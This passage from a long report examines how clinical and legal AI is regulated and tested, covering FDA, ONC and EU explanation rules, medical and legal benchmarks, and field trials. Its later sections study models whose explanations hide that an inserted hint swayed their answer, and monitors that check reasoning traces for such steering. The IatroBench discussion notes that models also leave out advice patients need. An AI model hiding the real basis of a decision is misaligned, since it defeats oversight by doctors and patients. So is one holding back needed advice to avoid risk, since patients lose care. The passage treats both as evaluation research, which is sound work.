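
Two of the agency's examples are nearly identical products that rank treatments by using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details to search a database of clinical studies. The one for cancer drugs does not count as a device, because the doctor gets the full study reports with a note on the strength of each, can see which studies best match the patient, and learns the basis for the ranking. The one for depression treatments shows the doctor which facts it took from the patient's record, but it provides neither the full reports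 nor the matching studies, so it counts as a device.

Another example that fails is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer discloses that it trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the doctor can't tell which facts the software used from the patient's record, how independent the test cases were of the training cases, or which variables drove the suggestion. The FDA treats these gaps as enough to make the software a device, even though it only offers options and is not for urgent use.

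Developers of language models have trouble providing everything on this list. They can seldom describe the training text well enough for a doctor to judge whether it represents her patients. Retrieval makes the logic easier to explain. A tool that quotes a guideline with its date and matches the patient's facts to each criterion looks much like the kidney failure example that the agency says would pass. But the guidance gives no method for showing that the model reached its answer through the matching shown on the screen. And since an exempt product isn't reviewed before sale, normally only the developer judges whether its explanation is good enough.

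### The federal label for AI in health records

A second American rule covers predictive tools inside electronic health record software, such as a score for the risk that a patient will return to hospital. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which certifies this software, adopted the rule in late 2023, and as of December 2026 the rule has only weeks left to run. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes it as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

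Since January 2025, developers have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. These include who built the tool and who paid for it, the intended patients, the known risks, the training data, the test results and the plan for monitoring. The original proposal had only 14 attributes, according to Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation*. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label in a letter about the plan to abolish them.

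In October 2026, the health IT office (ONC) issued the final HTI-5 rule, which removes both the attributes and the duty to apply risk management to these tools. The main effective date is 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit office, GAO. ONC kept these cuts but scaled back others. Its fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria for removal, whereas the final rule removed 14, as Vaidya reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026).

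According to Nonalgorithmic, the office gave three reasons for the cut: clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of commenters opposed the cut, and some answered that the labels' real readers were the hospital teams that buy and monitor tools. That answer seems right, because the office judged the labels by whether doctors read them during care, but their main use was in hospital committee meetings months earlier.

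Leaving safety to the FDA also has limits, because many of these tools fall outside device review. A developer that relies on the exemption for decision support should still give doctors the inputs, the data and the validation results. But the agency's list doesn't include who paid for the tool or how the developer will monitor it, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again at every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the product without it.

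### What a person in Europe can demand

EU law gives rights of explanation to the person a decision affects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The conditions are tighter for health data, for which the organisation will usually need explicit consent. The person can generally demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

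Lawyers argued for years over whether those words meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the EU largely settled the matter in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which balances the two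 sides' interests.

The "actually applied" standard is hard to meet with a language model. If the model refuses a renewal and then writes a plausible explanation, but nobody knows whether the explanation describes how it reached that decision, the deployer has arguably not met the standard. A deployer that used a written rule for the decisive step could meet the standard with a two-sentence explanation.

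These rights weaken once a human takes part in the decision. If a doctor in Vienna considers the request and refuses it, the decision is no longer solely automated, but it may still be if she signs whatever appears on the screen. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court held that a credit score was itself an automated decision where the lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a clinic whose doctors never depart from the software's recommendation. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions but kept people's rights to be told of a significant decision, obtain human intervention and contest it.

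Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A litigant could use it against a court that relied on AI to apply the law to the facts. The list also includes emergency triage and public bodies' decisions on who is eligible for health care, but medical devices become high-risk by a different route, so a patient whose renewal was refused by a device would normally have no claim under Article 86. This is odd, because the refusal could harm her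 more than many decisions on the list would. It is also unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before the delayed duties for listed uses begin in December 2027.

### Should anyone require explanations at all?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks explaining a complex model is the wrong aim. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation of such a model can't be completely faithful, meaning it can't always name the factors that produced the conclusion. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which.

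Rudin also denied that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful factors such as age and test results. In her best-known example, from criminal justice, a handful of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use. She proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The pneumonia project supports her position, since the team chose the model whose faults it could see and correct.

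Her evidence is strongest for tables of data, but much of the information in medicine and nearly all of it in law is text. No interpretable model can question a patient about her dizziness or read a builder's contract. But the step that decides the case is often simpler than the steps that collect the facts. Rule 12 is a very small interpretable model, and Garfield's hand-written court rules follow the same approach. A readable rule can still be wrong, and it took somebody with medical knowledge to see that the rule about asthma was dangerous.

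Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, puts proof of accuracy ahead of explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Medicine has also adopted harmful treatments because a convincing theory supported them. London argues that careful testing for a defined use is what protects patients, and that a rule favouring explainable systems over more accurate ones could lead to deaths.

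The obvious objection to London's position is the pneumonia model, which was accurate but would have sent asthmatics home. A defender of that position can reply that testing had shown only that the model predicted deaths under the usual care, and that choosing whom to treat at home is a different use that needs its own test. This reply is sound, but it depends on somebody noticing the difference, and people in that project noticed because they could read the rules. A developer can also alter a language model at any time, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial.

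London's argument is weaker in law. We can check whether aspirin relieved a headache, but many legal disputes settle before a court decides who was right, so there may be no outcome to check a legal opinion against. The reasons are also a large part of what the client pays for. Accuracy does little, too, for someone who wants to contest a decision. If a system wrongly refuses a patient's renewal, its 95% accuracy rate is no use to her, but it might help her a good deal to learn that the system recorded her blood pressure as 96 when it was 126.

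In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam doubt that post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has answered, can justify a decision about a single patient. One example is the heat map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of an X-ray most affected the model's answer. It may highlight an area of the lung without showing whether the model responded to a sign of disease there or to something irrelevant. The doctor assumes the model responded to whatever she would have looked for herself, and is reassured. They accept that such methods can help developers audit a model over many cases, but for safety in individual care they would rely on thorough validation.

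That criticism applies fully to heat maps and estimated weights. It applies less to a counterfactual obtained by rerunning the system, because that is a direct observation of what the system does. The criticism also doesn't settle the legal question, because a European patient has a right to information about her own case, which validation results don't satisfy, however good they are.

All this work came before language models were in general use. They have made London's test harder to run, because a system that will answer nearly any question has no single defined use to validate. In one respect, they have also worsened the problem that Ghassemi and her colleagues described, because they supply, in good prose, the medical reasoning that a heat map left to the doctor.

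The system's written explanation gives people an argument they can check on its merits. A doctor can open the guideline and see whether a blood pressure reading of 96 with dizziness calls for a review, and a solicitor can look up the limitation rule. These checks are worth making even if the explanation had nothing to do with how the model decided, because the doctor's own decision then rests on grounds she has verified. But they can't reveal a factor that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the system refused the patient's request because the patient collected her last tablets late. The doctor would read a sound argument about low blood pressure, agree with it, and have no reason to think about the refill date. Someone would have to change that date and run the request again to find out whether it affected the decision.

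## Testing whether the system is competent

A hospital or law firm can learn little from one well-explained refusal about how the software will handle the next thousand requests. It can draw on four main kinds of evidence, which range from cheap exam-style tests to expensive tests in real practice.

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | The model answers set questions | Whether it has the knowledge | Whether it gathers the right facts, or whether anyone follows its advice |
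| Simulated case | The model works through an invented or past case, and experts grade it | Whether it asks, decides and plans well | How it copes with real patients, clients and records |
| Silent running | The system handles live cases, but nobody acts on its output | How it performs on the deployer's own cases | What happens once people rely on it |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the system | Whether patients or clients do better | Rare harms, or the effect of the next version |

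Most comparisons of doctors with AI belong in the second row. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in Nature Medicine, lists recent comparisons and warns that most rely on simulated or written cases, so they don't establish that a system is safe or effective with real patients.

### Examination questions

Licensing exams no longer separate strong systems from weak ones. Leading language models get nearly perfect marks on medical exams, and OpenAI's GPT-4 passed an American bar exam in 2023. Newer benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a marking scheme, use messier material. HealthBench, which OpenAI developed with 262 doctors and released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and the later GPT-5 scored 67.2%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, they scored 0.0% and 46.2%. But averages hide the bad answers.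 According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower, and models were still unreliable in emergencies.

HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases in which a clinician asks the questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the benchmark adjusts its scores for answer length, because longer answers can sway automated marking. The same paper describes PhysicianBench, which tests something closer to what a hospital would buy. It gives the software 100 tasks inside an electronic health record and checks whether the software left the record in the right state.

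In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors wrote answers to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of doctors compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. They rated the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model ChatGPT's free users get, above the doctors' answers on every criterion, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI both built the model and ran the test, so a hospital has good reason to want somebody else to repeat the test.

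Any of these scores means less if the model's training data included the answers, a problem known as contamination. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tests whether software reaches the same conclusions as published reviews of medical evidence. It uses conclusions published from July 2026 onward, but its author still doesn't claim that it is free of contamination.

Keeping some test questions secret works better. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a safety benchmark from questions that doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford, and published only some of the cases. They trained two models on the public cases to see how cheating would affect the scores. Both got nearly full marks on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems under test showed that gap. They also changed details that should not have affected the advice, such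 as an item of medical history, and every model did worse.

### Simulated cases

A simulated case also tests whether the system asks for the right facts. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in Nature, compared Google's AMIE with 21 primary care doctors over 100 simulated cases, each spanning several visits. Specialists graded both without knowing which was which. AMIE's management reasoning was "non-inferior", meaning it was not worse than the doctors' by more than a margin fixed in advance.

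In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system being tested starts with a few lines about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each with a price, before committing to a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors, including one who argues against the favoured diagnosis and another who watches the cost. At its best it solved 85.5% of the cases, while 21 British and American doctors averaged 20%. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) reports that a system of this design also beat generalist doctors on emergency admissions, again in a controlled benchmark.

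The gap is so wide partly because the doctors worked without books, search engines or colleagues on cases that a generalist would normally pass to a specialist. The journal also chooses cases because they are puzzling, and none of the patients are healthy, so the game can't show whether the software would order expensive scans for someone with a cold.

### Running silently beside professionals

In silent running, the deployer feeds live cases to the software and stores its answers, but nobody sees the answers until the professional has decided. Patients face no added risk, and the professional's decision stays independent. A clinic could run a renewal system this way for a few months and compare its answers with the doctors' decisions and what later happened to the patients.

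In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients in Boston chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment, and 98 of them kept the appointment. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's records eight weeks later, in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%.

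Neither patients nor their doctors saw AMIE's treatment plans. Graders who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's plans and the doctors', but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value. The comparison of diagnoses is less reliable, because the doctors received AMIE's list of diagnoses before the appointment and about half of the final diagnoses rested on a doctor's judgement without a confirming test.

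The study left out emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and patients needed a computer. Halfway through, the team replaced the underlying model with a faster one to cut delays, so the figures cover two systems. Nobody carried out AMIE's plans, so the study doesn't show whether they would have helped.

### Trials in practice

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a tool called AI Consult that reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors read notes from the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls,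 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a later randomised trial, which assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the AI and enrolled 9,691 patients. ReachMD reported that treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of cases with the AI and 2.0% without it, no measurable difference, but that the notes and treatment planning improved.

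Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so a tool has little room to improve outcomes. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.7%, and more to account for each clinician treating many patients. The tool may therefore have helped some patients without the trial detecting it. But the reviewers in the earlier study judged written notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can reduce the errors reviewers find without improving treatment. Alastair Denniston, in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, concluded that AI can be "integrated safely into real clinical workflows". The trial supports this for common, short-term problems, though it is too small to rule out a slight increase in treatment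 failure.

More can go wrong when patients use the software themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to act out, and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three models from 2024 named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. A control group, who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge, named a relevant condition more often than the people using the models. The control group and the people using the models did not differ significantly on where to seek help.

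Information got lost in both directions between people and the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important facts. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but usually among wrong suggestions, and people often failed to pick it out. When two people described symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

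Cheaper tests without human users had not revealed these problems. In several scenarios, the models scored above 80% on related examination questions, but people using them scored below 20% on the scenarios themselves. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it found a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it struggled with different scenarios than people did. OpenAI says that its 2026 models are better at asking for missing information, which addresses one of these faults. Only a new test with ordinary users would show whether the faults remain.

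In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 American doctors wrote better treatment plans with AI than without it, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. The doctors exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the AI per case on average, and often left out sound recommendations it gave them.

The trial that would provide the most evidence about AMIE has no results yet. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes this nationwide randomised study with the American healthcare provider Included Health as still under way.

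### Legal research tools against lawyers

Legal AI has had fewer tests, most of them examinations. *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study first released in 2024, tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with about 200 questions. Between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the point. The products have changed a good deal since then, but it is still worth testing whether the sources support the answers, because when a cited case is real, the error is only apparent to someone who reads it.

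Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, has run the best-known comparisons of these systems with lawyers. Law firms supplied more than 500 samples of legal work for its first report, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). The lawyers in the control group didn't know about the study and received the tasks as ordinary client requests, so they had no reason to try harder than usual. They scored 70.1% on research in EDGAR, the American database of company filings, against 55.2% for the only AI product that attempted it, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

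The next report, in October 2025, tested three legal AI products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 legal research questions. The scores covered accuracy, support from valid legal sources and whether a client could use the answer. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products beat the lawyers and finished within four points of one another. That narrow gap matters to a firm deciding whether to pay for a specialist product instead of using ChatGPT. Scott's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) adds that the lawyers still did better on questions that needed more nuance.

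Vendors can decline to take part, which weakens both reports because buyers see only the scores that vendors were willing to show. LexisNexis withdrew from the first. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) noted that important companies were missing from the second, and that at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results published. Vendors also test their own products. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), a Thomson Reuters executive describes lawyers reviewing the company's CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks from its own benchmark. That is a sensible way to find faults, but a law firm would learn more by setting tasks from its own closed files.

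Randomised trials in law have mostly used students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do six legal tasks, none of them for a real case, some with AI and some without. The two AI tools tested made the students faster and often improved their work. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no legal database to draw on, also led to more invented material, while Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, did not noticeably do so.

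Running a trial on legal outcomes is hard when cases take years and most settle. Debt recovery is an exception because the results arrive within months and anyone can count them. A firm like Garfield could record how many of its claims the court rejects for defective paperwork, how many the debtor defends successfully and how much money clients recover, and compare these figures with those for claims that people prepare themselves.

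### Better than whom?

Whether an AI system is "better than doctors" depends on which doctors it is compared with. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), four doctors each worked through a different set of real emergency visits for chest pain. Two of them had dangerous-miss rates of about 26%, close to the best AI system's 22.4%, while a third missed half. A developer that compared this system with only the third doctor could have claimed that it was more than twice as safe.

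The researchers also set aside 70 of the doctors' 377 submissions as lapses of attention, which makes the doctors' performance look better than it was. This may still be fair, since people paid to work through old cases probably get careless in ways they wouldn't with a patient in front of them.

Other studies used very different comparisons. The doctors in Microsoft's study had no reference books, while those in OpenAI's had the internet and no time limit. The lawyers in the Vals reports worked without generative AI, which was a reasonable baseline, but fewer lawyers work that way every year. Wu and colleagues also included doing nothing as a comparison, which most studies omit. Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than for any AI system they tested.

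It is usually most useful to compare the system with what the person would get without it. For the Utah patient, that may be a covering doctor who approves renewals with little review, or no tablets over the weekend. The plumber is unlikely to hire a litigation solicitor over £2,000, so without the software he would write a letter himself or give up on the debt. This comparison sets a low bar and suits only decisions about whether to offer the service at all. When a deployer wants to remove a doctor's review from a system that already has one, it should compare the system with and without the review.

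### What counts as a mistake, and who marks it

In the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built, three doctors rated each of 4,249 possible actions for the harm of taking it and the harm of omitting it. Following the AI systems' advice carried a risk of severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a test that the system never suggested. A reviewer who checks only whether the system's statements are true would therefore miss most of the severe errors.

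*IatroBench* (2026), which fixed its predictions and analysis in advance, found the same pattern in six models. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.09 for harm through bad advice, but 1.13 for harm through what it left out. A model that avoids saying anything risky can produce this result by withholding what the patient needs. Omissions can be difficult to mark, however. Wu and colleagues concede that their strict marking often penalised an answer for implying a step without stating it. A developer could improve its score on such a test by making every answer longer, which would give the doctor more to read.

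Doctors are too slow and expensive to mark thousands of answers, so language models now do much of the marking. The usual check is whether the AI marker agrees with doctors as well as doctors agree with each other. In Wu and colleagues' test, the AI marker's agreement with doctors was 0.80 and doctors' agreement with each other was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) assembled 9,217 scores by doctors so that others can run the same check on their AI markers.

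Skipping this check can change a result. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review the Penda visits, it found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, whereas the doctors had found 13% fewer. In *IatroBench*, Anthropic's Opus marked the answers of six models, one of which was also an Opus model and got the lowest score for omissions. An outside marker would have removed the suspicion of favouritism, though the score doesn't prove there was any.

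### Finding the rare, dangerous case

Suppose a dangerous condition affects one patient in 1,000. A run of 500 ordinary visits has about a 61% chance of containing no such patient at all, so the software could miss the condition every time and still get a perfect result. Even a clean record proves less than it seems to. If 500 cases produce no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one in 170. For the 100 AMIE chats that nobody had to stop, the corresponding figure is 3%. (Utah faced the same arithmetic in deciding how many reviewed renewals should come before autonomy.)

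Testers can address this by seeking out such cases. For the renewal system, they could collect the records of 200 past patients who should not have had an automatic renewal, because of pregnancy, failing kidneys or a dose that had become too strong, and count how many renewals the system stops. For the debt system, they could collect cases involving claims under a deed, part payments that restart the limitation period and customers who have gone bankrupt. They should report the miss rate on these dangerous cases separately from performance on ordinary ones. The test set also needs some harmless cases that look dangerous, because otherwise a system that refused everybody would pass.

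### Why agreement is a weak measure

A high concordance rate can conceal weaknesses in how agreement was measured, as Doctronic's own study shows. Besides the 81% match on the leading diagnosis, Hayat and colleagues reported that the treatment plan matched in 99.2% of the 500 visits, but the clinicians had received the AI's notes beforehand. A language model decided what counted as a match. Its instructions for a looser comparison were generous enough to let it treat "lower back pain" as consistent with "sciatica". A doctor who reviewed 97 apparent mismatches also found that the model had been too strict in 36 of them, where the two diagnoses were the same in different words.

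Two of the paired notes printed in the paper show how agreement between the AI and the clinician misleads. A 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, and the AI ranked a viral infection as the most likely cause. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep throat, a fact missing from the AI's note, and decided to treat the woman for strep. The AI had planned a strep test, with antibiotics only if it was positive. The study still counted the treatment plans as matching. Under "plan", the clinician had written only that they had gone over the plan "from intake", which appears to mean the AI's note. If so, the judge was partly comparing the AI's plan with itself.

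In the other pair, a woman who had recently finished antibiotics for a urinary infection had severe pain in her side. The AI suggested kidney stones or a kidney infection as the cause and proposed urine tests and a scan. The clinician recommended ibuprofen and told her to watch for further symptoms. This counted against the AI as a disagreement, although the reviewing doctor thought the AI's note was better.

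Agreement alone doesn't establish accuracy. If the clinicians were right in 90% of cases, then with 81% agreement the AI could have been right in as few as 71%, if the clinician was right in every disagreement, or as many as 91%. The study can't narrow this range because nobody followed up the patients. No doctor systematically reviewed the matching cases either, though the AI and the clinician could both have been wrong in them. The reviewer of the mismatches could tell which notes came from the AI, and preferred the AI's in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine.

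All the authors own shares in Doctronic. In their list of limitations, they say that the findings "show agreement, not accuracy". Yet a page earlier they write that the system can produce "an accurate diagnosis and a safe treatment plan in virtually all cases", a claim their method can't support.

Even a correct diagnosis is a poor guide to the quality of a system's tests and treatment. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested Doctorina, a different product despite the similar name, on 150 primary care cases. The correctness of its leading diagnosis correlated only weakly with the quality of the tests it ordered (0.24, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) and even more weakly with the quality of its treatment (0.14). In 23 cases, it named the right diagnosis but its tests or treatment fell below the "good" standard.

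An AI system that often disagrees with doctors may still be competent. In a study of 461 online visits at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, the AI and the doctor agreed in 56.8% of them. Where they differed, reviewers rated the AI higher 64% of the time, according to UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality*. The doctors did better when symptoms changed or the patient needed a physical examination.

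Concordance is still useful as a warning sign. If a renewal system that has agreed with its doctors 90% of the time drops to 80% in a week, someone should find out why. A sudden rise should also be investigated, because the doctors may have stopped forming their own view. To measure competence, a clinic would have to hide the AI's answer until the clinician had decided, have doctors review a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements, and contact the patients afterwards. Hayat and colleagues recommend the first and third of these steps for future studies.

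## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even a competent system may give reasons that didn't produce its decision. For example, it might refuse to renew a prescription because of a late refill but cite low blood pressure. Testers can check for this by changing the case, running it again and comparing the answers. The result can matter legally, since some European patients have a right to know the procedure actually applied to their data.

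### How reasons and answers come apart

A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, by choosing one likely word after another. Each choice comes from billions of arithmetic operations on the text so far, and nothing in the process inspects those operations and reports on them. The explanation is a prediction of what an explanation would look like at that point in the text. The model's training text contains many medical explanations that cite symptoms and test results, but very few in which a doctor admits to taking the diagnosis from the referral letter.

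A reasoning trace can be closer to the model's real reasons, because the model writes it first and then uses it as input for the answer. But that answer may already have been likely before the model wrote the first step. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes two ways a hint in the question can affect the reasoning. It can produce an argument so bad that the same model would reject it if it hadn't seen the hint, or it can add a slight, unstated bias that builds up over many steps. A reader is unlikely to notice the slight bias, because each sentence looks reasonable by itself.

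Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations did not mention the pattern. Models trained to write long reasoning traces do better, but Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that when these models used a hint, the share of traces that mentioned it was often below 20%.

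### Changing something that shouldn't matter

The most common test looks for an influence that the explanation leaves out:

1. Collect past cases and run each one several times unchanged, to see how often the answer varies by itself.
2. Change or add one thing that should make no difference to a competent professional, and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the cases again and count the answers that moved.
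4. Read the explanations for those answers and count how many admit the influence.

The second step needs some medical or legal knowledge. Lisinopril can harm an unborn child, so software that treats a woman of 35 differently from a man may be working correctly, even though sex is the usual example of a factor that shouldn't matter. Her surname or insurer would make a clearer test. For the plumber's claim, the test could use the customer's nationality.

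Adding a hint at the expected answer is a stronger test. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint, including an endorsement by a Stanford professor, a reminder of the model's own supposed earlier answer, and a note that the automatic marking system expects a certain letter. All six hints for a question point to the same wrong option, so any difference in the results comes from the kind of hint. In a clinic, the hint might be a stray line in the notes saying that the last prescriber was happy to continue the prescription.

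Suppose the clinic adds that line to 200 old requests that the software had correctly referred to a doctor. (The figures are invented.)

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Requests run with the added line | 200 |
| Answer changed from "refer" to "renew" | 60 |
| Changed, and the explanation mentions the line | 15 |
| Changed, and the explanation doesn't mention it | 45 |

The disclosure rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%. In the other 45 cases, the explanation probably left out something that had changed the decision. The clinic therefore can't assume that a factor played no part just because the explanation doesn't mention it.

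In 75% of the cases where the answer changed, the explanation didn't mention the line, but this is not the share of the system's explanations that are false. The test provides no information about the 140 cases where the answer stayed the same. In the 45 cases where the explanation omitted the line, some of the stated reasons may also have contributed to the answer. The 15 explanations that mention the line could still omit something else. With only 60 changed answers, the true disclosure rate for this cue could be anywhere from about 16% to 37%, and another cue would need its own test.

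Some answers may also change by chance. If 10 of the 200 switch to "renew" when the clinic reruns the requests with nothing added, then roughly 10 of the 60 changes had nothing to do with the line, and the disclosure rate would be nearer 15 out of 50, or 30%.

The clinic should worry more about the 60 patients than about the 25% figure. Because of a stray note, they got renewals that a doctor should have considered first. The clinic would need to fix that even if every explanation mentioned the note.

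### What inserted hints do to medical answers

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 exam-style questions. In one version, the sentence was an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option. In the other, it was a bare statement that the wrong option was correct. All three models they tested picked the suggested option more often after the bare statement. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked it 49% of the time after the bare statement and 21% after the invented claim. The rates were 62% and 43% for one open model, and 73% and 63% for another.

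They then checked 1,153 of the questions to see where the added sentence came up. The reasoning traces mentioned it in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of sentence, but the visible responses did so in only 7% to 90%. GPT-5.4's responses left out the bare statement in 87% of cases, and 61% of those silent responses had chosen the suggested wrong answer. In about half of all cases, then, a doctor would have seen a wrong answer with no sign of where it came from. (These percentages include questions where the model resisted the suggestion, so they aren't comparable with the clinic's 25%.)

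The trace figures come only from the two open models, because OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's full trace. This deprives anyone supervising the system of useful evidence. With false alarms on 5% of clean answers, a second model caught 78% of steered answers from the better open model's traces, but at most 32% from any model's responses. The researchers used the same data to write its instructions on what to look for, so it would probably catch fewer in new cases.

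In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested a blunter hint on three commercial products, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 100 exam questions, they told the models that a wrong option was correct, and the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others did.

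A model trained to follow instructions should arguably defer when somebody tells it the answer, as a junior doctor might defer to a consultant. But the junior doctor should then record the consultant's advice in the notes, and most of these explanations didn't mention that the model had been told the answer.

Some older weaknesses have faded. When Afolabi and colleagues repeated the experiment on the position of the right answer, the position hardly affected the models. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found that patients' demographic details had little effect on the answers of two older GPT models. The models' explanations seldom cited those details, so they count as faithful in this respect. But the study used only 30 medical questions, far too few to rule out bias in less common situations.

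### Taking away a reason the system gave

The opposite test starts from the explanation. The tester removes a fact the system cited and runs the case again. If the answer stays the same, the fact may not have influenced it.

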